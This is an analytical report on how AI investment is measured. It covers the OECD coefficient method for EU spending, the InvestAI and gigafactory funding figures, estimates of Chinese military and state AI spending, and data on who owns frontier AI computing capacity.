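The method attributes €188 billion of the European total to the private sector and €69 billion to the public sector. It defines the public sector as three industries: public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. This definition includes private hospitals and excludes state-owned railways. The €69 billion is what these industries spent, which may differ a lot from what governments paid.

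The pay of computing specialists makes up €48 billion, or about 70%, of the public figure. Without it, the public total would be €21 billion. The coefficient for this pay is one of the weakest, because it compares student places with working specialists and doesn't measure how many people work on AI. The coefficient ranges from zero in Slovenia to 57% in Romania.

The public share of specialist pay is 48%, which seems too high, since most computing specialists presumably work for companies. Fonteneau and colleagues say they multiplied each sector's average pay by the number of specialists, but they don't explain how they divided the specialists between the sectors. If they used the national total for both sectors, they counted every specialist twice.

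### If a coefficient is wrong

Doubling a coefficient doubles the result for the spending it applies to. The effect on the European total depends on how large that spending is.

| Coefficient doubled | Total | Public part |
|---|---|---|
| None | €257 billion | €69 billion |
| Specialist pay | €358 billion | €117 billion |
| Hardware, software and telecoms | €352 billion | €81 billion |
| Research, both parts | €290 billion | €74 billion |

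The paper's own range of €220 billion to €294 billion is narrower than these changes would suggest. The team calculated it by raising and lowering each coefficient by an amount based on how much it varies between countries. A coefficient that is wrong by a similar amount everywhere would vary little and so get a narrow range, which means the range is little evidence that the coefficients are right on average.

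The team also tried mixing in other coefficients, for example by averaging the patent figure for software with the one for specialists. The European total fell by only 6%, but Romania's rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion and France's fell from €44.1 billion to €36.7 billion. The European total is more stable than the national totals, partly because errors in different countries offset each other.

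An older estimate from the Commission's research centre differs far more. It also used national accounts, and put EU investment in AI at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020. Growth can't explain most of the gap, because the new method implies about €28 billion for AI software alone in 2019, well above the older estimate of total AI investment a year later.

### Counting the same money twice

National accounts record research under the organisation that does it, even if somebody else pays. If a company spends €100 million on AI research and a government grant covers €40 million of it, the accounts record the full €100 million under the company.

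| Way of counting | Public | Private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By who does the research | €0 | €100 million | €100 million |
| By who pays | €40 million | €60 million | €100 million |
| Grant added to the company's research | €40 million | €100 million | €140 million |

The OECD method follows the first row, so it counts the grant once, as private investment. An analyst who adds a separate tally of grants, such as the OECD's 2021 study of research projects, to the national accounts estimate counts grants twice. Moving the €40 million from the private column to the public one avoids this.

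The method probably also counts some salaries twice. Statistical offices value in-house software by what it costs to produce, which is mostly pay. If a company pays an engineer €80,000 and she spends half her time writing software that the company will keep using, the accounts record at least €40,000 of software investment. Before applying its coefficients, the OECD method counts that amount as software and her full €80,000 salary as skills. Fonteneau and colleagues argue that AI is so new that all of this work can count as investment, but they don't describe any step that removes the overlap.

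### Old coefficients and new data centres

The estimates are for 2023, but the latest patent data are from 2021 and the counts of student places from 2020–21. Both predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the surge of spending on AI data centres that followed.

In a hypothetical example, a country spends €10 billion a year on computer hardware, of which 20%, or €2 billion, is for AI. Two years later, companies buy an extra €5 billion of AI chips. Actual AI spending is now €7 billion out of €15 billion, but the old 20% coefficient gives an estimate of only €3 billion, capturing a fifth of the increase.

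Newer patents would only partly fix this, because a company can fill a data centre with imported chips without anyone in the country filing a patent. The coefficient can even move in the wrong direction, as it did in 2023, when the European estimate for data and equipment fell largely because AI's share of patents fell.

The OECD is considering updates for 2024 and 2025, and the European Commission (2026) plans to use the method in its new AI Observatory. The international rules for national accounts, revised in 2025, list AI as an asset for the first time. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under these rules by 2029 or 2030 at the latest, with tentative figures from some countries sooner. The official estimates will probably be much lower, since the new rules treat AI as a kind of software and exclude staff training and brands.

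### Europe and four other countries

The paper compares the EU with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only for research and for data and equipment. The EU total for these categories alone is €129 billion.

| 2023 | AI research | Public share of research | Data and equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €89.8 billion | 26% | €224.1 billion | €313.9 billion |
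| European Union | €33.4 billion | 16% | €95.4 billion | €128.8 billion |
| United Kingdom | €5.0 billion | 43% | €22.8 billion | €27.8 billion |
| Canada | €2.6 billion | 46% | €21.8 billion | €24.4 billion |
| Japan | €10.5 billion | 11% | incomplete | incomplete |

The United States invested about 2.4 times as much as the EU. The ranking is probably right, but the ratio is less certain because patent rules differ between countries. The paper's text gives a figure of about €10 billion for British AI research, twice the figure in its table.

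The 26% public share of the American research figure comes to about €23 billion, or roughly $25 billion. That is about eight times the $3.1 billion that federal agencies reported for fiscal 2023. This is partly because the agencies leave out secret programmes, while the OECD figure includes research that universities and hospitals pay for themselves. But so large a gap suggests that the coefficients also label a lot of ordinary research as AI.

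National announcements in Europe are far below the estimates too. Germany set aside €3 billion for its 2019 to 2025 AI strategy and later added €2 billion, an average of about €0.7 billion a year. Under the OECD method, the estimate for Germany is €59 billion for 2023 alone. Even if only a fifth of that was public, the public share would be about 17 times the announced yearly average. Most of the difference is existing spending, such as salaries, that governments would not announce in an AI strategy.

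### The European auditors' findings

The EU's AI investment targets were vague about what they covered. In 2018 the European Commission called for €20 billion of public and private AI investment over 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year over the following decade. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that the Commission had no documented assessment to justify these targets and hadn't specified how to measure them.

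It was also unclear how much each country should contribute. Of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey, only nine had multi-year targets for public AI spending. The Commission stopped its own monitoring and had no comparable data for 2022 or 2023.

The auditors could check the Commission's narrower promises about research money from the EU budget, but they had to find many of the grants themselves by searching project titles for terms like "machine learning". They found €1.4 billion for 2018 to 2020, just short of the €1.5 billion target. For 2021 and 2022 they again found €1.4 billion, against a target of €2 billion, mainly because the EU adopted its new research programme late.

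Even some spending labelled as AI was doubtful. The auditors examined 20 investments from a fund for AI and blockchain companies. In 60% of cases, the company hadn't demonstrated a breakthrough in AI, and about half of the companies were based outside the EU.

The auditors recommended that the Commission label AI spending consistently across the whole EU budget. Warso and Keseru report in *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) that the Commission rejected this because of the cost and administrative burden, and that national governments backed it in November 2024. Three months later the Commission announced a much larger sum.

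### InvestAI

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, launched InvestAI to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors pledged €150 billion of that. InvestAI was to add the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

InvestAI's €200 billion has no stated yearly breakdown, and it is less than the OECD method's estimate of €257 billion for 2023 alone. The smaller figure doesn't make InvestAI unimportant, because a new computing centre adds capacity in a way that existing programmers' salaries don't. But the two figures can't be added together or used to calculate a growth rate.

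Much of the public money isn't new. The European Commission (2025) said its initial funding would come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, which funds research, and InvestEU, which mostly provides guarantees for other lenders. Warso and Keseru note that the Commission promised in 2018 to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from two EU programmes, then presented the same figure as a new milestone in its Apply AI Strategy.

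The public share of InvestAI is clearest for the gigafactories. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven of them. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that the Commission expected up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. The public part would be at most 5% of InvestAI's original €200 billion. The public money would buy computing time at the centres, so governments would be customers as well as funders.

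Even the €10 billion is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the amount committed at only about €1 billion. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reported that 18 of the 27 member states had pledged about €3 billion in total. EU funding cannot exceed national commitments, so unless governments pledge more, the public total could reach only about €6 billion.

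The EU's share of the funding also depends on future budgets. A regulation from January 2026 caps the EU's contribution to EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body, at €4.12 billion, which has to cover ordinary supercomputers as well as gigafactories. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), EuroHPC expects most of the public money to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028.

| Sum | What it is |
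|---|---|
| €200 billion | Political target for public and private investment |
| €50 billion | InvestAI's own part of the target, including private money it hopes to attract |
| €20 billion | Planned gigafactory fund, with no final legal structure as of June 2026 |
| €10 billion | Most that the EU and governments expect to provide for gigafactories |
| €3 billion | National pledges for gigafactories |
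| €1 billion | Amount committed when bidding opened |

No gigafactory had received a contract by early December 2026, so the tender had not yet paid for any computing. The Commission moved the first deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December for one of the two types of project, with decisions due in early 2027.

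Europe is spending public money on AI computing through 19 smaller centres called AI Factories. The EU chose the first of these in December 2024, before it announced InvestAI, so counting them as a result of the new plan would again mix old money with new. The Commission still has no common label for AI across its budget, so it is unclear how much other spending it attributes to InvestAI.

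## Estimating what China spends

China publishes yearly totals for defence and for science, but neither has a line for AI. Outsiders have to estimate AI spending from other records, such as army purchasing notices, grant descriptions, company registrations and the accounts of listed firms. Their estimates range from a few hundred million dollars a year of visible army contracts to $700 billion of support for every kind of industry, so what each one covers matters a great deal.

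### Army purchasing notices

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, posts many of its purchases online to attract bidders. *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), collected 66,207 of these records from April to November 2020. Many were requests or cancellations, but 18,354 were notices of equipment contracts awarded by the PLA, its research institutes or state-owned arms companies.

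The team searched the contract names for 14 broad terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They threw out 180 that had little to do with AI, including some about military education that matched on the word "learning". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the total.

Only 205 of the 343 contracts included a price. The average was $240,000, and the largest was $3 million, for a system that manages drone data. Together they were worth about $49 million, far too little to be all of the PLA's AI spending, so estimating the total required scaling that figure up.

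The estimate is based on China's official defence budget, which was $209 billion in 2021. Equipment took 41% of the budget in 2017, the last year for which China gave details. The same share of the 2021 budget is about $86 billion. If 1.9% of equipment spending went to AI, the PLA would spend $1.6 billion a year on it.

The estimate's weak point is that 1.9% is a share of the number of contracts, not of the money spent. The cheapest AI contract, $1,300 for an alarm detector, counts as much as the $3 million one. If AI contracts are smaller on average than other equipment contracts, $1.6 billion is too high. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought it was more likely too low and called it a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much AI funding goes to research instead of equipment.

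They didn't publish an error range. If the notices were a random sample, chance alone would put the figure between about $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion. The choice of contracts makes a much bigger difference:

| Contracts used for the AI share | AI share | Implied yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| The 343 AI contracts | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
| The same, without 121 for drones and other vehicles | 1.2% | $1.0 billion |
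| All 523 keyword matches | 2.8% | $2.5 billion |
| Only those from the army, navy and other service branches | about 5% | $4.3 billion |

The last row may be the most relevant to the PLA's own budget. Service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts. Arms companies and institutes, which also buy parts and office supplies, awarded most of the rest.

The estimate also depends on the official defence budget, which leaves out several kinds of military spending. SIPRI starts from the official figure and adds military costs that China records elsewhere, such as the paramilitary police, the coast guard, payments to retired soldiers, and extra research and construction. Some of these additions are estimates, because China doesn't publish its military research budget. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a study of Chinese industrial policy, cites SIPRI's figure of $240 billion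 for 2019. That is around 30% higher than the official budget for that year, which was roughly $185 billion if we work back from the 2021 budget at its usual growth of about 6% a year.

Raising the $1.6 billion by 30% would give $2.1 billion. That correction is probably too large, because much of what SIPRI adds is spending on police and pensions, which are not equipment.

### Was China level with the United States?

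Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA's AI spending was roughly equal to that of the American military. They paired their own floor of $1.6 billion with a ceiling of $2.7 billion from an earlier CSET study, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019). But the floor is for equipment in 2020, while the ceiling is for research in 2018. Because these are different kinds of spending, adding them would make more sense than treating them as two ends of one range.

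The US estimate has a similar problem, because it depends on whether unmanned and autonomous systems are counted. The team put US military spending in 2020 at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for those systems. Over a third of the Chinese contracts were for such vehicles. China's estimated spending is $1.6 billion with vehicles included, compared with $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion for the United States, and $1.0 billion without them, compared with $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The two countries' spending looks similar only when vehicles are excluded, and only if the scaling step is roughly right.

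### CSET's newer work

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keywords and language models to find 2,857 AI contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They checked some of the results by hand. The 2,090 notices with prices totaled $535.5 million.

If the unpriced contracts were about the same size as the priced ones, the total would be $732 million. That is $370 million to $440 million a year, depending on how one allows for a batch of notices missing from early 2023. This annual figure is about a quarter of the 2021 study's floor, but that doesn't mean spending fell, because the newer figure adds up visible contracts while the older one scales a percentage up to the whole equipment budget. McFaul and colleagues warn that their notices may not be representative, which is a good reason not to scale them up the same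 way.

The notices are more useful for trends. The PLA published 1,039 of them from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%, although the study reports 16%. Their value grew by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

The 2024 count is 3.6 times the 343 contracts counted for eight months of 2020. Some of that growth is surely real, but the newer study also counts virtual reality and data-processing systems, and its search probably missed fewer contracts. The average contract has hardly grown, at about $256,000.

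CSET's latest study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers an earlier stage of purchasing. It examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. In one, the PLA sought a system that could control over 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Such requests show what the PLA wants, but they may never lead to contracts.

Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. This could mean that the army is experimenting widely, or that it buys its expensive AI in secret. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by military task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The requests are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily repeat the work.

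Civilian agencies buy AI too, especially for surveillance. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year across all uses. The figure appears in a footnote that gives no year, and it is unclear whether it includes the army. It is well above the $0.8 billion to $2.9 billion a year found in searches of American federal contracts, but the searches differ too much for a firm comparison.

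### The 2019 estimate of research spending

Acharya and Arnold tried to estimate how much the Chinese government spent on AI research in 2018. The finance ministry reported 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) of research spending by central and local government, divided into basic research, applied research and experimental development. For each category, Acharya and Arnold found a programme with published project descriptions, worked out what share of it was AI, and applied that share to the category's total spending.

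The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. A keyword search of a grant database found 1,268 AI grants, worth 3.1% of the foundation's funding recorded there. In the foundation's own figures for its main grant programme, AI's share was 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. The final estimate of AI's share was 1% to 3%.

For applied research and development, they used the National Key R&D Programs. Of the 594 planned projects they reviewed, 22 passed a strict test, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method. A generous test, which also accepted robotics and "smart" infrastructure, raised the count to 85. They assumed that projects within a programme received equal funding, which put AI's share of the money at 3% under the strict test and 13% under the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10% because much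 of the money for the extra projects probably went on hardware.

Estimating defence research spending took more guesswork. The ministry didn't assign 308.8 billion yuan of its science total to any purpose. Acharya and Arnold assumed that up to 100% of this money was military, that 60% of it went to research, and that 1% to 10% of that research was on AI.

| Research in 2018 | All spending | AI share | AI spending |
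|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1% to 3% | $0.1 billion to $0.3 billion |
| Applied and experimental | $53.9 billion | 3% to 10% | $1.6 billion to $5.4 billion |
| Defence | up to $27 billion | 1% to 10% | $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion |
| Total | | | $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion |

Most of the total comes from the second row, which is based on a small sample. The funding calls in that sample proposed about $2 billion of spending, less than 4% of the category they represent, and most dated from 2019. Using the original 13% instead of 10% would have raised the upper end of the total to about $10 billion.

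Acharya and Arnold asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude of their figures, and their method was good enough for that. In 2018 an American general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that China's spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often repeated this as a figure for government research, which Jamieson hadn't claimed. Acharya and Arnold's estimate would have reached tens of billions only under much more extreme assumptions than those in the table.

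The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. CSET's later studies measure purchases by the PLA, so they don't update it. Beraja and colleagues were still citing it in 2024, by which time it had become "up to US$10 billion", without the bottom of the range. Applying the 2018 shares to a current science budget would probably give too low a figure, because AI has almost certainly taken a larger share of research since ChatGPT appeared.

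### The $184 billion in guidance funds

China also supports AI through government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that buy shares in companies in favoured industries. The best-known estimate, from Beraja and colleagues, is that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index repeats this figure.

They started with 1,863 government funds from two commercial databases of Chinese investments. These funds had $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. 73% of their investment went through other funds before reaching a company that makes or sells anything. They used company registration records, which list shareholders, to trace the money through up to four layers of ownership, and linked more than 90% of it to companies.

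To identify AI firms, they searched the business descriptions in 80 million registrations for terms like "machine learning", "robotics", "big data" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies matched, and 9,623 of those had received money from the government funds.

This is a very loose definition of AI. A maker of ordinary factory equipment could qualify by mentioning automation in its registration, and companies have little reason to leave out fashionable terms. The 1.4 million firms had produced an average of less than one piece of software each by 2023. The firms that government funds invested in averaged nearly 20, so they look more like genuine AI companies. But the method still counts all the money a company received, even if AI was a small part of its business.

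It is also unclear how much of the $184 billion came from the state. Beraja and colleagues describe how they traced investments but not how they separated the government's money from its partners'. The difference could be large. Suppose a city puts 2 billion yuan into a guidance fund and its partners put in 8 billion. The fund then provides a quarter of the capital of a second fund, which invests 400 million yuan in an AI company. The city's share of that investment is 20 million yuan.

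| What counts as state money | Amount |
|---|---|
| The whole investment in the company | 400 million yuan |
| The guidance fund's quarter of it | 100 million yuan |
| The city's fifth of that quarter | 20 million yuan |

Researchers don't agree on how much of a fund's capital the government usually provides. Beraja and colleagues write that it provides most of it, while Acharya and Arnold describe a small public contribution that attracts a much larger sum from partners. Those partners are often state-owned companies or banks, so even the 8 billion yuan in the example might be public money in a broad sense, though it wouldn't appear in a government budget.

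### Why it isn't a yearly budget

Beraja and colleagues find that the funds' AI investment grew steadily only from 2015. If nearly all of the $184 billion came after that, the average would be about $22 billion a year, compared with $8 billion a year if it were spread evenly over all 23 years.

Neither figure is comparable with a research budget. A fund that buys shares gets an asset that it may later sell at a profit, investing the proceeds in another AI firm. Adding up investments would then count the same money twice. DiPippo and colleagues count only 10% of guidance fund investment as a subsidy, assuming that the funds pay about that much above the market price. On that basis, the $184 billion would include about $18 billion in subsidies, or roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year. The 10% is a guess, but counting some fraction is more sensible than counting the full investment as a subsidy.

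Acharya and Arnold had made a rough estimate for 2018. They listed 48 funds that seemed to invest in AI or other advanced technology, with targets totalling $628 billion. They assumed that the funds had raised a third of this and invested a fifth of that money during the year, or about $40 billion. They also assumed that the share going to AI was about twice as large as in research programmes, which gave $2 billion to $8 billion. They thought the true figure was probably lower. The later study found that AI firms received 23% of government fund investment, more than the highest share Acharya and Arnold had allowed for. Its looser definition of AI probably explains much of the gap.

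Stanford HAI rightly cites the $184 billion to show that private investment figures understate China's total. But the two amounts can't simply be added, because they are based on different definitions of an AI company and may both include deals involving both state and private investors. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025. Adding the guidance funds would bring that to $316 billion, still less than half of the $757 billion in private investment in American AI companies.

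### New funds and computing subsidies

In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies, according to Stanford HAI. Like the figure for Europe's InvestAI, this is a target for several years, not a yearly budget. Earlier funds often fell well short of their targets. DiPippo and colleagues report that guidance funds had raised 5.65 trillion yuan by the end of 2020, about half of the 11.5 trillion they had planned.

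If the new fund also raised half its target, put 23% of that into AI firms and took ten years to invest it, it would provide about $1.6 billion each year, or about one-ninetieth of the announced sum. These assumptions could easily be wrong, and a fund run directly by the central government may do better than the local funds that make up most of the record.

Computing subsidies are harder to trace. Some Chinese cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented AI computing. If a voucher covers 30% of a 10-million-yuan bill, the public cost is 3 million yuan, but a press release might describe it as supporting a 10-million-yuan project. A company listed on the stock market may report the voucher among its subsidies, while a private start-up doesn't have to publish accounts. The broadest estimates of Chinese state support rely heavily on listed companies, so they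 share this weakness.

### Industrial policy as a share of GDP

DiPippo and colleagues, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated China's total spending on industrial policy, which they define as state action that moves resources towards particular companies or industries. Their estimate for 2019 was at least 1.73% of GDP, or $248 billion ($407 billion at purchasing power parity). In dollars, China spent more than twice as much as the United States. As a share of GDP, it spent more than twice as much as South Korea, which came second among the eight economies they compared.

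The total combines nine kinds of support, including cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land. The estimate of cash subsidies starts with the ratio of reported subsidies to sales at listed state-owned companies. Applying that ratio to the sales of all state-owned companies gives 304 billion yuan. The government doesn't publish total sales for private companies, so the estimate includes only the subsidies that listed private companies reported. The state-owned and private subsidies add up to 437 billion yuan ($63 billion), before a deduction to avoid counting research grants twice.

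The largest item was cheap credit, at 509 billion yuan ($74 billion). State-owned companies paid about 1.4 percentage points less interest on bonds than private ones, and 0.5 points less on bank loans. DiPippo and colleagues multiplied these gaps by state-owned companies' outstanding debts and added a small amount for export loans. The estimate covers state-owned companies in every industry, so much of it has nothing to do with advanced technology. It also leaves out cheap loans to private companies, which matter more for AI.

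They described the total as conservative. In September 2022, The Wire China reported that one of them, Scott Kennedy, had changed some of the assumptions and reached a much higher figure, 4.9% of GDP, or $700 billion. The underlying records had not improved in the four months between the two estimates, so the increase mostly shows how much the total depends on the assumptions.

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), by researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), later reached a figure close to Kennedy's, about 4% of GDP a year. It used the accounts of listed companies and China's land registry to estimate cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries, including support for both private and state-owned companies. The figure for 2023 was 4.4%, according to passages quoted in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China's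 Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*. Cash subsidies alone were 2.0% of GDP, more than CSIS' original total.

China's own reports give a much lower figure. *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2026) uses the subsidies that China disclosed to the World Trade Organization between 2001 and 2022, and finds that direct fiscal support levelled off at around 0.8% of GDP after 2008. This estimate may be consistent with the IMF figure, because it leaves out cheap credit and land, and because a government has little reason to disclose subsidies that its trading partners could challenge.

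None of these estimates separates AI from other industries, and CSIS' case studies include aluminium and electric cars. Applying an AI intensity coefficient of 1% to the CSIS total would give $2.5 billion, and 10% would give $25 billion, but there is no good evidence for either coefficient. Listed companies' accounts could help, since DiPippo and colleagues found that software firms received some of the largest subsidies relative to their profits. But someone would have to work out which of those firms' products were AI.

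The estimates may also be getting out of date. The US Chamber of Commerce published Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (2026), and its preface to the report describes Chinese state intervention as becoming broader. The Chamber lobbies for companies that compete with subsidised Chinese ones, so it isn't neutral, but the IMF figure for 2023 also gives no sign that intervention is declining.

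### Comparing the estimates

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, judged that Chinese government-led funding for AI probably exceeds US federal and state funding. This is plausible if guidance funds count at full value. Research budgets alone don't show which country spends more, because the range for China in 2018 starts at $2.0 billion, below the $2.4 billion that US agencies reported for fiscal 2021.

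Adding the estimates for research, army equipment and government purchases gives roughly $9 billion to $16 billion a year. This total is a reasonable guide to the scale of direct spending around 2020, but its parts come from different years and may overlap. It leaves out guidance funds, cheap credit and most secret programmes, and probably understates current spending.

| Estimate | Amount | Year | Coverage |
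|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | $535.5 million in total | 2023 to 2024 | Public PLA contracts for AI that gave a price |
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | At least $1.6 billion a year | 2020 | PLA equipment with AI or autonomy |
| Beraja and colleagues, purchases | $5.6 billion a year | Not stated | Government purchases of AI for all uses |
| Acharya and Arnold, research | $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion | 2018 | Public AI research, including $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for defence |
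| Acharya and Arnold, guidance funds | $2 billion to $8 billion | 2018 | Investment in AI by 48 funds |
| Beraja and colleagues, guidance funds | $184 billion in total | 2000 to 2023 | Investment in companies with AI terms in their registrations |
| Xiang and colleagues | About 0.8% of GDP a year | After 2008 | Direct fiscal support that China disclosed, all industries |
| DiPippo and colleagues | At least 1.73% of GDP ($248 billion) | 2019 | Nine kinds of support, all industries |
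| Kennedy's revision | 4.9% of GDP ($700 billion) | 2019 | The CSIS estimate with different assumptions |
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues | 4.4% of GDP | 2023 | Subsidies, tax benefits, credit and land for favoured industries |
| SIPRI | $240 billion | 2019 | All military spending, with no separate figure for AI |

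## Who pays for and owns frontier computing

Estimates of China's AI spending vary so much partly because they all rely on incomplete financial records. A ministry can also label almost anything AI spending. Computing capacity provides a separate check. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, housed in computing centres so large that they are hard to hide. Outsiders can estimate how many of these chips exist from sales figures, company filings, power permits and satellite images.

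Most of the public data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents because chips differ in speed. According to its *FAQ*, an H100-equivalent figure is the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would match the chips' peak speed.

### Counting data centres from satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure large AI data centres. They start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. The data centres produce so much heat that most of their cooling equipment sits outside, where satellites can photograph it. The researchers count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and work out how much power the computers inside can use. They then use the power figure to estimate the number of chips.

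A Google site in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, which implies 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI also estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power capacity, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. At that price, the $29.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for data centres and their first computers would pay for about 0.8 gigawatts, or less if hardened buildings cost more. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.246 gigawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. It belongs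 to SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, and would have cost about $47 billion at the same price per gigawatt.

The database covers 99 sites totaling 15.7 gigawatts, which would cost about $600 billion at the same price. Epoch AI estimates that these sites had 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%.

However, the database is a poor source on government machines. It mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and will eventually reach about 100 megawatts. Summit, the US government machine that was the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2019, needed only 13 megawatts.

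### How ownership has shifted since 2019

The best data on public and private ownership are older. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched the web for terms like "AI supercomputer", added machines from existing lists, and looked up each machine's chips, owner and location. They included a machine only if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance. This gave them about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025.

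Companies owned less than 40% of the computing capacity in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or funding.

Epoch AI found that public computing capacity still grew 1.8-fold a year, which would multiply it by 34 in six years. Private capacity grew faster, at 2.7-fold a year. Part of the growth in both came from faster chips, so spending rose more slowly than capacity.

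The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues probably found a larger share of government machines than of others, since governments publish more about their projects. The true public share could therefore easily be half the published figure. For example, if the dataset covered a hypothetical 30% of public capacity and 12% of the rest, the true public share in 2025 would be about 7% instead of 15%.

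Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* now lists this dataset as deprecated, so the 2025 breakdown is the last in the series. The newest ownership figures are based on chip sales. From these, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

All governments together must therefore own less than the remaining 29%, and probably far less, because that share also includes Chinese technology companies, smaller cloud companies and AI developers that buy their own chips. Epoch AI has no separate category for governments. It puts American national laboratories under "Other", and its "China" category covers chips sold to buyers in China, mostly companies.

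The number of AI supercomputers in a region is much less informative than their total computing capacity. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. But Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had 17 times as much capacity as the European Union when they included all kinds of ownership.

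### What companies spend

One common measure of private spending on AI is private investment, the money that investors put into AI companies through deals such as venture capital. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) puts this at $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025. American companies received $285.9 billion of it, European companies $20.9 billion and Chinese companies $12.4 billion.

The other measure is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. It captures what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres, which private investment leaves out. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists what the four biggest spenders planned for 2026 as of October:

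| Company | Planned capital expenditure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Total | $720 billion to $740 billion |

The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in all of 2024, so their annual spending will have nearly tripled in two years if they meet their plans. SpaceX planned to spend another $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

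Fitzgerald puts the total for the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, while Finance.ua puts it at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Most of the difference between the two totals arises because Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, a way of paying for equipment over time.

Growth rates differ more. Fitzgerald's total rose by 84% in a year. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and finds an increase from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion, or 118%. Its year-earlier total for five companies is lower than the Financial Times' total for four, so PYMNTS probably leaves out some leases.

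Stanford HAI's figure for Google's capital expenditure in 2025, more than $150 billion, looks wrong. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to double its spending to nearly $185 billion in 2026, which implies about $92 billion in 2025.

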